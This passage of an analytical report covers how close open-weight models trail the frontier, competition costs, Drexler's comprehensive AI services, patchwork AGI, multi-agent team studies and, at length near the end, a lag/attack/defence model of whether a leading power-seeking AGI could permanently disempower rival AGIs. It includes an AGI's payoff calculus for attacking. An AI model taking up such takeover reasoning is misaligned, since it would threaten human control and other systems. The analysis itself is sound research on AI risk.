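| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model with a higher score, same period | 6 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days is the shortest lag here, but a figure for one model on one day can't show that the average gap has narrowed. Epoch's average was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and slightly longer in early 2026. Individual tests can also make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a narrow benchmark of financial research.

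The choice of tests also matters when comparing models over longer periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once most models do well on an old test, their scores no longer separate them, and the trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are.

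Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. According to RedMonk, developers of open-weight models are also waiting longer after announcing a model to publish its parameters. Meta published Llama 2 the day it was announced, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1, and never published Behemoth, its largest planned model.

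A lag of several months may not matter to many users. RedMonk argues that what matters is when a model becomes good enough for practical work, and thinks open-weight models reached that point between April and July 2026. Cloutier and colleagues agree that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its business on.

### The cost of competing

High fixed costs could still reduce the number of developers. A market is a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable base models tends towards natural monopoly, while competition among less advanced models is likely to be intense.

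Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, serving each customer costs $10 a year, and there are 100 million customers. A single developer serving all of them would have to charge each $20 to recover its costs in a year. If four developers trained equally good models and split the market equally, each would have to charge $50. The single developer could charge $30, make a profit and drive the others out.

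This advantage shrinks as the market grows. With a billion customers, the single developer spends $11 per customer and each of the four spends $14, and a better product could easily outweigh that difference. But training costs have grown along with the market. By Epoch's rough estimates, xAI used about 24 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

Matching a leading model costs much less than building it first. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, almost exactly the same score as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. It estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation, although it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. In the example above, a follower with the same advantage would pay about $150 million for training instead of $1 billion. The leader has to keep paying for new models to keep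 the customers who need the best one.

Followers may save money partly by training their models on the outputs of a leader's stronger model, a method called distillation. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this improperly. If followers depend heavily on distillation, they will stay close only as long as leaders let others use their best models.

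Some developers do not need their models to make a profit. According to @IT's summary of RedMonk's research, Nvidia uses its models to sell more chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their cloud services. The Chinese government supports several developers of open-weight models, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Such support can keep a developer going in a market that would otherwise have room for only one.

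Developers that release open-weight models can also become more restrictive. Meta has moved from the open-weight Llama models to Muse Spark, which is closed, and Moonshot imposed stricter licence terms on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have to grow and sell at profitable prices to justify valuations that RedMonk puts at close to $1 trillion. The current number of leading developers may therefore depend on how long investors are willing to wait for profits.

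Almost all developers also depend on a small group of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use for training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones. Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google, which also build models, for computing power. Publishing a model's parameters does not remove this dependence. Kimi K3, for example, is too large for most people to run on their own machines, so they have to rent computing power.

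If several developers rely on the same chips or data centres, a supplier, or a government with power over it, could reduce their number faster than competition would. A government might also do this by banning certain models, and the White House has suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese ones. Within about a week of that suggestion, 235 companies had signed an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. This supports Critch's view that people resist such concentration. Many signatories had a commercial interest in these models, which also fits the multiplicity thesis.

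### Models that developers hold back

In 2026 the leading developers began to restrict access to some of their strongest models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners in its Project Glasswing and did not plan to make it generally available. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, also with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

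Restrictions like these weaken two of the four pathways. When a developer withholds a model, customers cannot buy it and rivals find it harder to copy. The restrictions also make public comparisons less reliable. For example, Epoch's table of scores lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score. A developer could be much further ahead in private than its public models suggest.

Three companies restricted access to a powerful model within the same year, which suggests that the leading developers continued to replicate one another's capabilities even as access for everyone else narrowed. Barry's estimate implies that an open-weight model could match the cyber capabilities of a publicly available closed one after about half a year. The delay would be longer for capabilities that a developer keeps to itself.

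### One developer, a handful or many

A handful of developers appear to be at the frontier, with a larger group not far behind. Only three companies have led Epoch's index since GPT-4's release. But by early August 2026, at least ten developers had released a model within 14 points of the top score, or about a year's progress at the recent rate. Six were American and four Chinese.

Customers use models from outside the top three. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to models from many developers. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. This probably overstates their share of the whole market, because businesses that want to switch between models are more likely to use OpenRouter. But it shows that many businesses will switch when they can.

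Developers have usually replicated one another's advances within months, which supports the multiplicity thesis. This record gives less reason to expect many developers at the very top, where costs are highest and companies can withhold their best work. The number of developers could also fall quickly if investors lost patience or governments intervened. These lags also come from a period when people still directed most AI research. If AI systems took over that research and made it much faster, a four-month lag could amount to years of progress at the earlier pace.

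## The case that general ability will come from many specialised tools

Some researchers expect general ability to come from many limited tools working together. People who predict one dominant AI system, or several rival ones, usually assume instead that each powerful system will be general on its own. If these researchers are right, AI tools could together do nearly every task before anyone has built a single system that can.

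### Comprehensive AI services

The fullest account of this view is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thinks that researchers who picture superintelligence as an agent pursuing goals model it too closely on an idealised human decision-maker. He looks instead at how developers produce AI systems through research and development, and at the services those systems provide by performing tasks.

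AI can also take over the tasks that make up AI research. Suppose a company wants a tool that translates technical manuals. One service could gather the training text, another could propose a design, and others could train and test the result. An improvement to any of these services would make the next tool quicker to build. AI technology would then improve itself without any individual system rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky expects this feedback to happen inside one system, while Drexler expects it to be distributed across many, which is closer to Hanson's picture of growth across a whole economy.

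As the services multiply, they cover more tasks, including developing new services. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". General intelligence is then a property of the whole set, because the set can produce a service for whatever task comes up. Some services may be agents, but progress does not depend on them. Drexler expects strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then the services will probably already provide superintelligent abilities.

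This would change the prospects of an agent that tried to take over, because its opponents would have very powerful tools of their own. Drexler also argues that a system of competing services need not behave like one agent with one goal, even if every service in it is rational. He doesn't conclude that the services would be safe, since people could use them to build dangerous agents or to do harm directly.

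Drexler both describes where he thinks AI development is going and recommends that direction. If developers build general agents instead, that counts against his description, but he could still be right that they should not.

### One base model behind many services

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, when developers still trained most AI products separately, each for a narrow task. Developers now usually adapt one base model to many tasks.

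Adapting one base model to many tasks can cost much less than training a separate model for each. Suppose training a good enough model from scratch costs $1 billion for each of 100 tasks, or $100 billion in all. If a base model costs $10 billion and each adaptation costs $10 million, the same 100 tasks cost $11 billion. Separately trained tools would also arrive gradually, starting with those for the cheapest or most profitable tasks, whereas no adapted tool can arrive until someone has spent the $10 billion on the base model. After that, each new task costs only $10 million.

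The most serious problem for Drexler's account is that many specialised tools may run on the same base model. A legal assistant and a coding assistant built this way are thin layers on one general model, and may share nearly all their parameters. Because competing at the frontier is expensive, there could be thousands of services but only a few base models.

Drexler has since accepted much of this. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, and admits that language models turned out very differently. He concedes that they weaken his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, and that general agents may be easier to build than he thought. But he still thinks his abstract account fits, because developers use extra training and instructions to adapt general models to particular jobs, and he thinks generality makes this specialisation easier.

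That is a fair description of many AI products, but it drops part of the original claim. The 2019 claim was that the set of services would have the general ability. Much of that ability now belongs to a single component that many services share, and its owner could use it for something other than a bounded service. The remaining claim is mainly that people will often get what they want by using AI for limited jobs, even when the underlying model could do far more.

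### Tasks that do not divide

The AI researcher Richard Ngo anticipated part of this problem in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo reasoned that if many services also needed similar faculties, combining those services into one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining.

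Ngo was sympathetic to the forecast that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than humans. He doubted that the services would remain competitive after that, partly because many complex tasks are hard to divide. He gave the example of writing his post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

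He objected only to parts whose roles people must specify or understand, because he expected structures that an AI learned for itself to outperform them. Drexler's proposal is attractive largely because people can understand the parts, so this objection matters even if general ability turns out to be modular.

Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo argues that an overseer able to do this for arbitrary tasks would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the services to pursue them. He expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, but they would then still disagree about how well tasks can be divided.

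Competition could also lead companies to remove the people who keep the services separate. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. The services might then merge into one decision-making system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

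Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. Services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but a combination of weaker services is less able to compete with a unified agent. Base models have made the safety problem more pressing, since a bounded service may now contain a very capable general model.

### General ability that nobody designed

Drexler mostly describes services that people develop on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider how general ability could appear without anyone planning it. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills and tools.

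Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. They say that the group can do financial analysis, although no single agent can.

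The example depends heavily on which agent has which tools. If Agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might produce the report alone. Developers can give a general model all these tools, so the division of labour may reflect how someone set up the agents more than any limit on what one agent could do.

Cost is a better reason to expect specialised tools. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if general models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Developers would then put more effort into systems that send each task to a suitable agent, and people would mainly organise and check the work.

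It is unclear how long this advantage will last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold each year. If a general model does a task for 16 cents and a specialist does it for 4, two years of fourfold falls would reduce those costs to 1 cent and a quarter of a cent. The specialist would still cost a quarter as much, but the saving per task would have shrunk from 12 cents to less than 1, and someone would still have to choose, test and maintain the specialist. The saving might justify that work for a company with billions of tasks, but probably not for a small one. The paper also notes that more advanced models might need much more computing power, which would keep the best ones expensive.

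Agents can pool their skills only if they can find one another and exchange work, which shared agent protocols make easier. A group of agents might gain general ability gradually as it acquired skills, or suddenly when someone introduced a better system for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

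Such a group could act as a single agent or remain a collection of separate agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare one possibility to a corporation, which can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. In another, agents without a common aim trade in a market and together achieve what none could alone. Only the corporation-like group could, as a whole, try to dominate its rivals, although a participant might gain control of the market.

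Genewein and colleagues discuss the role of collectives after AGI exists. They describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and name large groups of agents as one of four routes to it. The others are scaling up existing AGI, a new kind of AI, and AI that improves AI. Several of these routes could operate at once. The agents in such a group could each already be general, so this route does not require the patchwork hypothesis to be true.

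### Recognising a patchwork

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how fast new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also look for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

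This is a sensible starting point, but it sets no threshold for "enough" kinds of thinking. Observers would also have to know what each agent could do alone, and an agent might fail alone only because its owner had denied it a tool. A network could then meet the test because of how people had assigned permissions.

The hypothesis is also based on the patchy abilities of individual agents, but one piece of evidence for this patchiness is out of date. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that agents could not complete long tasks, and that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. A later correction lowered recent scores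 by up to 20%, which still leaves that horizon above four hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest its tasks can reliably measure.

A model that can complete long software tasks may still lack other skills that people have. But as single agents improve, fewer tasks remain that only a group can do. Under the patchwork hypothesis, general ability will first come from a network of specialised agents, though a single general agent might reach it sooner.

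### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether several agents do better than one. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
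- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debated with one another.
- A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let the agents exchange some messages directly.

The single agent and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so an agent working alone could take more steps than each member of a team. One model was no longer available for two of the tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, team and task.

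| Task | Success rate of one agent | Centralised team, relative to one agent | Independent team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

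Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, averaged over all tasks and kinds of team. Decentralised teams did best on web searches and office tasks, but their gains there were below 10%.

The type of task mattered far more than whether a team was used. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an item by looking up the recipe and moving the materials into place. A team had one agent handle the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

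Tomašev and colleagues therefore chose the kind of task on which teams do best. But single agents completed about a third of the financial tasks, so the teams were improving on an ability that individual agents already had. The Minecraft result supports Ngo's point that some tasks can't be divided. The web search results, at least, give less support to his concern about a powerful overseer, since teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator.

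Kim and colleagues also find that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. When they later added the software and command-line tasks, this proposed threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 cases. If the threshold holds, teams of agents will become less useful as models improve.

The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. A single agent succeeded at 62.9% of the office tasks, yet decentralised teams still gained 5.6%. The statistical term behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the paper's analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same set of tasks. The term that remains significant shows only that success rates are higher on tasks that a single agent does well, not whether adding agents helps.

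They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not rates of wrong answers. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that one agent failed.

Larger teams spend much more effort on coordination. A single agent took about seven turns on a task, and a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts 157 for a team of ten. In trials with up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best with seven, and centralised teams of the stronger one gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number, about eight, for building web applications. Each agent processed the least text at that size, although the total kept rising as teams grew. However,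 the amount of text per agent does not measure the quality of the software.

This evidence tests Drexler's view and the patchwork hypothesis only indirectly. The agents in the main experiments ran on the same model and differed in their roles, so the results concern the division of labour, not specialised training. Equal budgets also put teams at a disadvantage if a customer would pay more for a better result. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models may need less help with these tasks, though people will also give them harder ones.

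### A proof that specialists learn faster

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, claim to show mathematically that specialists are far more efficient than one general model. They first argue that if each task has its own ideal parameters, a single model that minimises its average error over all tasks will not be ideal for any of them.

They then compare how quickly errors fall with more training examples. For a single model, they take the error to be roughly proportional to *N*^(−1/*D*), where *N* is the number of examples and *D* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs can vary. For *K* specialists, they take it to be roughly proportional to *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the most complex subtask. Halving the error therefore takes 2^*D* times as many examples for the single model and 2^*d* times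 as many for the specialists. If *D* is 20 and *d* is 3, the single model needs about a million times as many examples and the specialists need eight times as many.

This result depends largely on its assumptions. The tasks are assumed to separate cleanly, with a router that sends almost every input to the right specialist. The single model is assumed not to benefit from structure in the data, so it has to learn as if examples could fall anywhere in all 20 dimensions. But the data has the same simple structure whichever system learns from it, and a single model that picked up on that structure would also need far fewer examples. A large model may also have room for parameters that work well on many tasks at once, and what it learns from one task may help with another.

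Liao and colleagues consider mistakes by the router and conclude that there is a best number of specialists, because having too few or too many increases the error. Yet both parts of their formula rise with the number of specialists, unless dividing the work further also simplifies the hardest subtask. They acknowledge that real teams of agents often fail, but attribute this to poor design, since their result applies only to well-designed teams.

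Even if the proof were sound, it would not be a reason to prefer separately built tools. Many leading models use a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each piece of text to particular parts of the model. Liao and colleagues accept that this design fits the routing case in their theory, so one company could get the advantage inside one model.

### Whether diverse teams beat the best individual

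In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that major intellectual breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents. They do not count a mixture of experts as a group, because its parts learn together and share the same blind spots. They want agents that approach a problem differently, so that one can continue where another gets stuck.

Singer and Garzino Demo also expect diverse groups to keep investigating unpopular ideas. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. A few kept working on it, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were a cause. Singer and Garzino Demo think groups of AIs could likewise let some members take risks while others remain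 cautious.

The claim that diverse groups can beat groups of experts relies on a theorem that Hong and Page published in 2004. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) sets out the theorem's assumptions and gives a small example. A problem has four possible answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in order from worst to best. The first solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. The second can only improve *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, a team of both reaches *b*, then *c*, then *d*. The first solver is better on average, but any number of copies of it starting from *a* would get stuck at *b*.

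The example shows both how diversity can help and how much the theorem assumes. All solvers agree on which answers are better, and none makes an answer worse. If the group gets stuck before reaching the best answer, some solver in the available pool can improve on its answer. Under these assumptions, a varied enough group always finds the best answer, while the theorem's experts are copies of one solver that sometimes fails. Romaniega argues that under more realistic assumptions, including that no solver is copied, ability matters more than diversity.

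Research on groups is mixed. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many misleading partial solutions and there are many ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier studies and reports that diversity matters more when groups estimate a quantity, but that individual ability tends to matter more on hard technical and mathematical problems. Many of the problems people most want AI to solve are of the second type.

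Singer and Garzino Demo add that AIs avoid the personal friction of human teams, so their coordination overhead is often negligible. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' results, in which teams that exchanged messages took 3.5 to 6 times as many turns as one agent and sometimes did much worse.

Kim and colleagues also ran a small test of diversity itself, with 13 teams that combined different models to find information on the web. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model in each team. But these teams were looking for existing information, whereas Singer and Garzino Demo expect diversity to help most with scientific discovery, where nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

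## Whether the first system could shut out the others

An AI system that gets ahead of its rivals can dominate them only if it acts before they are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a comparison of times in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper they posted for comment. They consider two strategic, power-seeking AGIs and ask whether the leader could permanently disable the follower.

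### The lag, attack and defence model

The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
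- Defence time (DT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival, provided the rival has not finished its defence.

Suppose the leader's takeoff begins on day 0. Its attack can come on day TT + AT. The follower begins LT days later, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

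TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

This is the same as AT − DT < LT, which means that a follower survives only if defending takes less time than attacking and the difference is greater than the lag. If an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes 15, the difference is 25 days, so the follower survives a lag of 20 days but not one of 30. If defence is slower than attack, the leader wins however small the lag is.

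### When takeoff time matters

It is surprising that the leader's chances should be the same whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. Bostrom thinks the course of a takeoff matters a great deal. In his example, a project needs nine months to reach the crossover point, where the system mainly drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader that starts six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, before its rival reaches the crossover point in month 15.

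In the model, the attacker's power makes no difference, because an attack always beats an unfinished defence and never beats a finished one. That is hard to believe when a superintelligence attacks a much weaker system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later versions could make the leader's chance of winning depend on the computing power each side spends on the conflict. One of their formulas for this chance is *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*), where *C*₁ is the leader's computing power, *C*₂ is the follower's and *m* sets how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the computing power wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and eight times in nine if *m* is 3. Under a rule like this, Bostrom's point would matter again, because faster growth turns the same lag in time into a larger gap in power.

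Takeoff time also does not cancel out if the two AGIs take off at different speeds. The leader then wins if AT is less than LT + DT plus the extra time the follower's takeoff lasts. Some researchers expect an "alignment tax", meaning that an AI whose makers give it human values will be slightly less capable. Suppose this tax adds 20 days to the more careful developer's takeoff. The leader gains 20 days if that developer is behind and loses 20 days if that developer is ahead.

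### Two numerical cases

Nobody knows the true values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each time as normally distributed. They give no units, but the times can be read as days.

| | Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | About 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

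The leader wins when LT + DT − AT is above zero. If the three times are independent, this quantity is also normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

With the long lag, its mean is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 and its variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.3. Zero is about 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader is almost certain to win.

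With the short lag, the mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and the variance is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.4. Zero is now 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and a normally distributed quantity exceeds that level about 0.3% of the time.

The near-certainty in the second case depends on the small standard deviations. If the standard deviation of attack time were 15 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 22%. Estimates of how long one superintelligence would need to disable another are surely at least that uncertain.

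The draft also offers a rougher method for people who can only rank the three times. The leader always wins if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, which is true of four of the six possible orders. In the draft's example, someone who expects a lag of months and an attack time of days gives those four orders a combined probability of 92%, so the leader's chance of winning is at least that high. It could be higher, because the leader can win even when the attack takes longest, as long as it takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds if the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5.

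### Whether attack is quicker than defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally, from cybersecurity research, that attack will probably be quicker than defence. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But the advantage may depend on how much each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), model ground invasions and cyberattacks and find that, in both, growing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

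Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each find some of them at random, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. If each finds one, the attacker's flaw is almost certainly still open. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 open flaws to use. If each finds 90, the attacker has about nine, and if each finds all 100, it has none.

The draft mentions this effect but still leans towards the view that attack has the advantage. That seems wrong for the AGIs it discusses, since two of them fighting for survival would presumably invest heavily in finding flaws. But the follower would still have to do that work before the attack came, and its lag would leave it less time.

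The definition of an attack also sets a high standard, because breaking into a rival's computers is not enough if its developer can restart the model from an offline copy. To disable such a rival permanently, the leader might have to destroy or seize machines in several places, which would probably take much longer than a cyberattack.

Evidence about lag time is better but indirect. Leading developers currently match one another's public models within weeks or months, but that is the gap between product releases. The theoretical model depends on the gap between two takeoffs, neither of which has happened. If that gap were seven weeks, the follower would be protected only if defence were more than seven weeks quicker than attack.

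### What the model assumes

The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

1. The leader either attacks or pursues other goals, and the follower either defends or pursues other goals.
2. The leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as they can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AGIs.
5. An attack succeeds if the defence is unfinished and fails otherwise.
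6. There is only one round of conflict.
7. Neither AGI knows what the other has decided to do.
8. The two cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in turn, starting with automatic attack. A leader that weighs its options will attack if

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > (value of not attacking)

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success. Suppose it values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if *p* is above 50%. If retaliation would lower the value of failure to −100, *p* has to be above 75%. If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

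If winning were worth far more to the leading AI system than sharing power, it would probably attack its rivals unless failure would leave it much worse off. Developers might be able to change how much it values winning. For example, an AI that cared mainly about the near future would gain little from removing a rival.

Letting each AGI choose whether to attack or defend makes less difference. A follower that attacks can beat a leader that defends itself only if LT + AT is less than DT, and the follower risks being destroyed while it prepares.

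#### Uncertainty about who is ahead

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that uncertainty about which AGI leads makes attacks less likely. An AGI that may be behind has less reason to expect its own attack to succeed and more reason to fear an attack. Developers that keep their best models private may already be creating this uncertainty.

This conclusion holds only if a follower that chooses defence has a fair chance of finishing in time. Suppose an AGI estimates that it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind, and that an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. If it is behind, its rival can attack in month two, before its own defence is ready in month seven. Defending would not save it in that case, whereas attacking would succeed if it were ahead. Uncertainty could then make both sides more inclined to attack.

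#### More rivals

A leader with several rivals has to defeat all of them, and each has its own lag, attack and defence times. If the leader had a 90% chance of defeating each of nine rivals and the results were independent, it would defeat all nine only about 39% of the time. It would also have to divide its resources among nine attacks.

The results of attacking each rival might not be independent. If all nine had the same flaw, one method of attack could defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect variety among AGIs to protect them, because a leader would need a different plan to defeat each one.

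#### Defence by people

In the basic model, the follower has to build its own defence after its takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that engineers could shorten DT by finding and patching flaws earlier, perhaps with AI that does this automatically.

If people could finish the whole defence themselves, takeoff time would matter again. Suppose they finish it *H* days after the leader's takeoff begins. The leader then wins only if TT + AT is less than *H*, and the lag no longer matters. If the defence takes 60 days and the attack takes 10, a leader with a 20-day takeoff can finish its attack in time, but one with a 90-day takeoff is too late. A slow takeoff would therefore help human defenders, though it doesn't help a follower that has to defend itself.

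The model does not cover an AGI's attack on humanity, because people have no takeoff or lag of their own. Such a conflict would probably look more like a conventional war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model for that case and argues that information failures and broken commitments are especially likely between people and AGIs.

#### Bargaining

War usually harms both sides, so they have a reason to make a deal. The political scientist James Fearon described two conditions under which rational parties may still fight. Each may have secrets and a reason to bluff about them, or one may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold between AGIs. A follower that handed over some of its computing power would only make the leader stronger, and the leader could still attack afterwards.

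Large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. AGIs might also find a way to make promises they could not break, such as by handing control of their weapons to a system that both sides had inspected. The model does not rule this out. If that system had enough authority, it might be a singleton that nobody had imposed by force.

### How AI research could help a leader

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the leader's attack takes 100 days to prepare, the follower's defence takes 50, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources made both take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the defence 75, and the follower would finish its defence 24 days before the attack was ready.

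AI progress could make a lead decisive without making it any longer. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 20, and the follower is 49 days (seven weeks) behind the leader. The follower survives because its defence is ready after 69 days, before the attack is complete. If better AI makes both attack and defence ten times faster, they take 10 days and 2 days. The lag is still 49 days, so the defence is ready after 51 days and the leader wins easily.

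Faster research does not necessarily lengthen the lag. Two developers that follow the same accelerating path seven weeks apart will stay seven weeks apart, although the gap in ability between them will grow. The lag lengthens if the follower's research speeds up less than the leader's did at the same point. This could happen if the leader had already bought most of the available computing power, or if the follower had been learning from the leader's models and the leader stopped releasing them.

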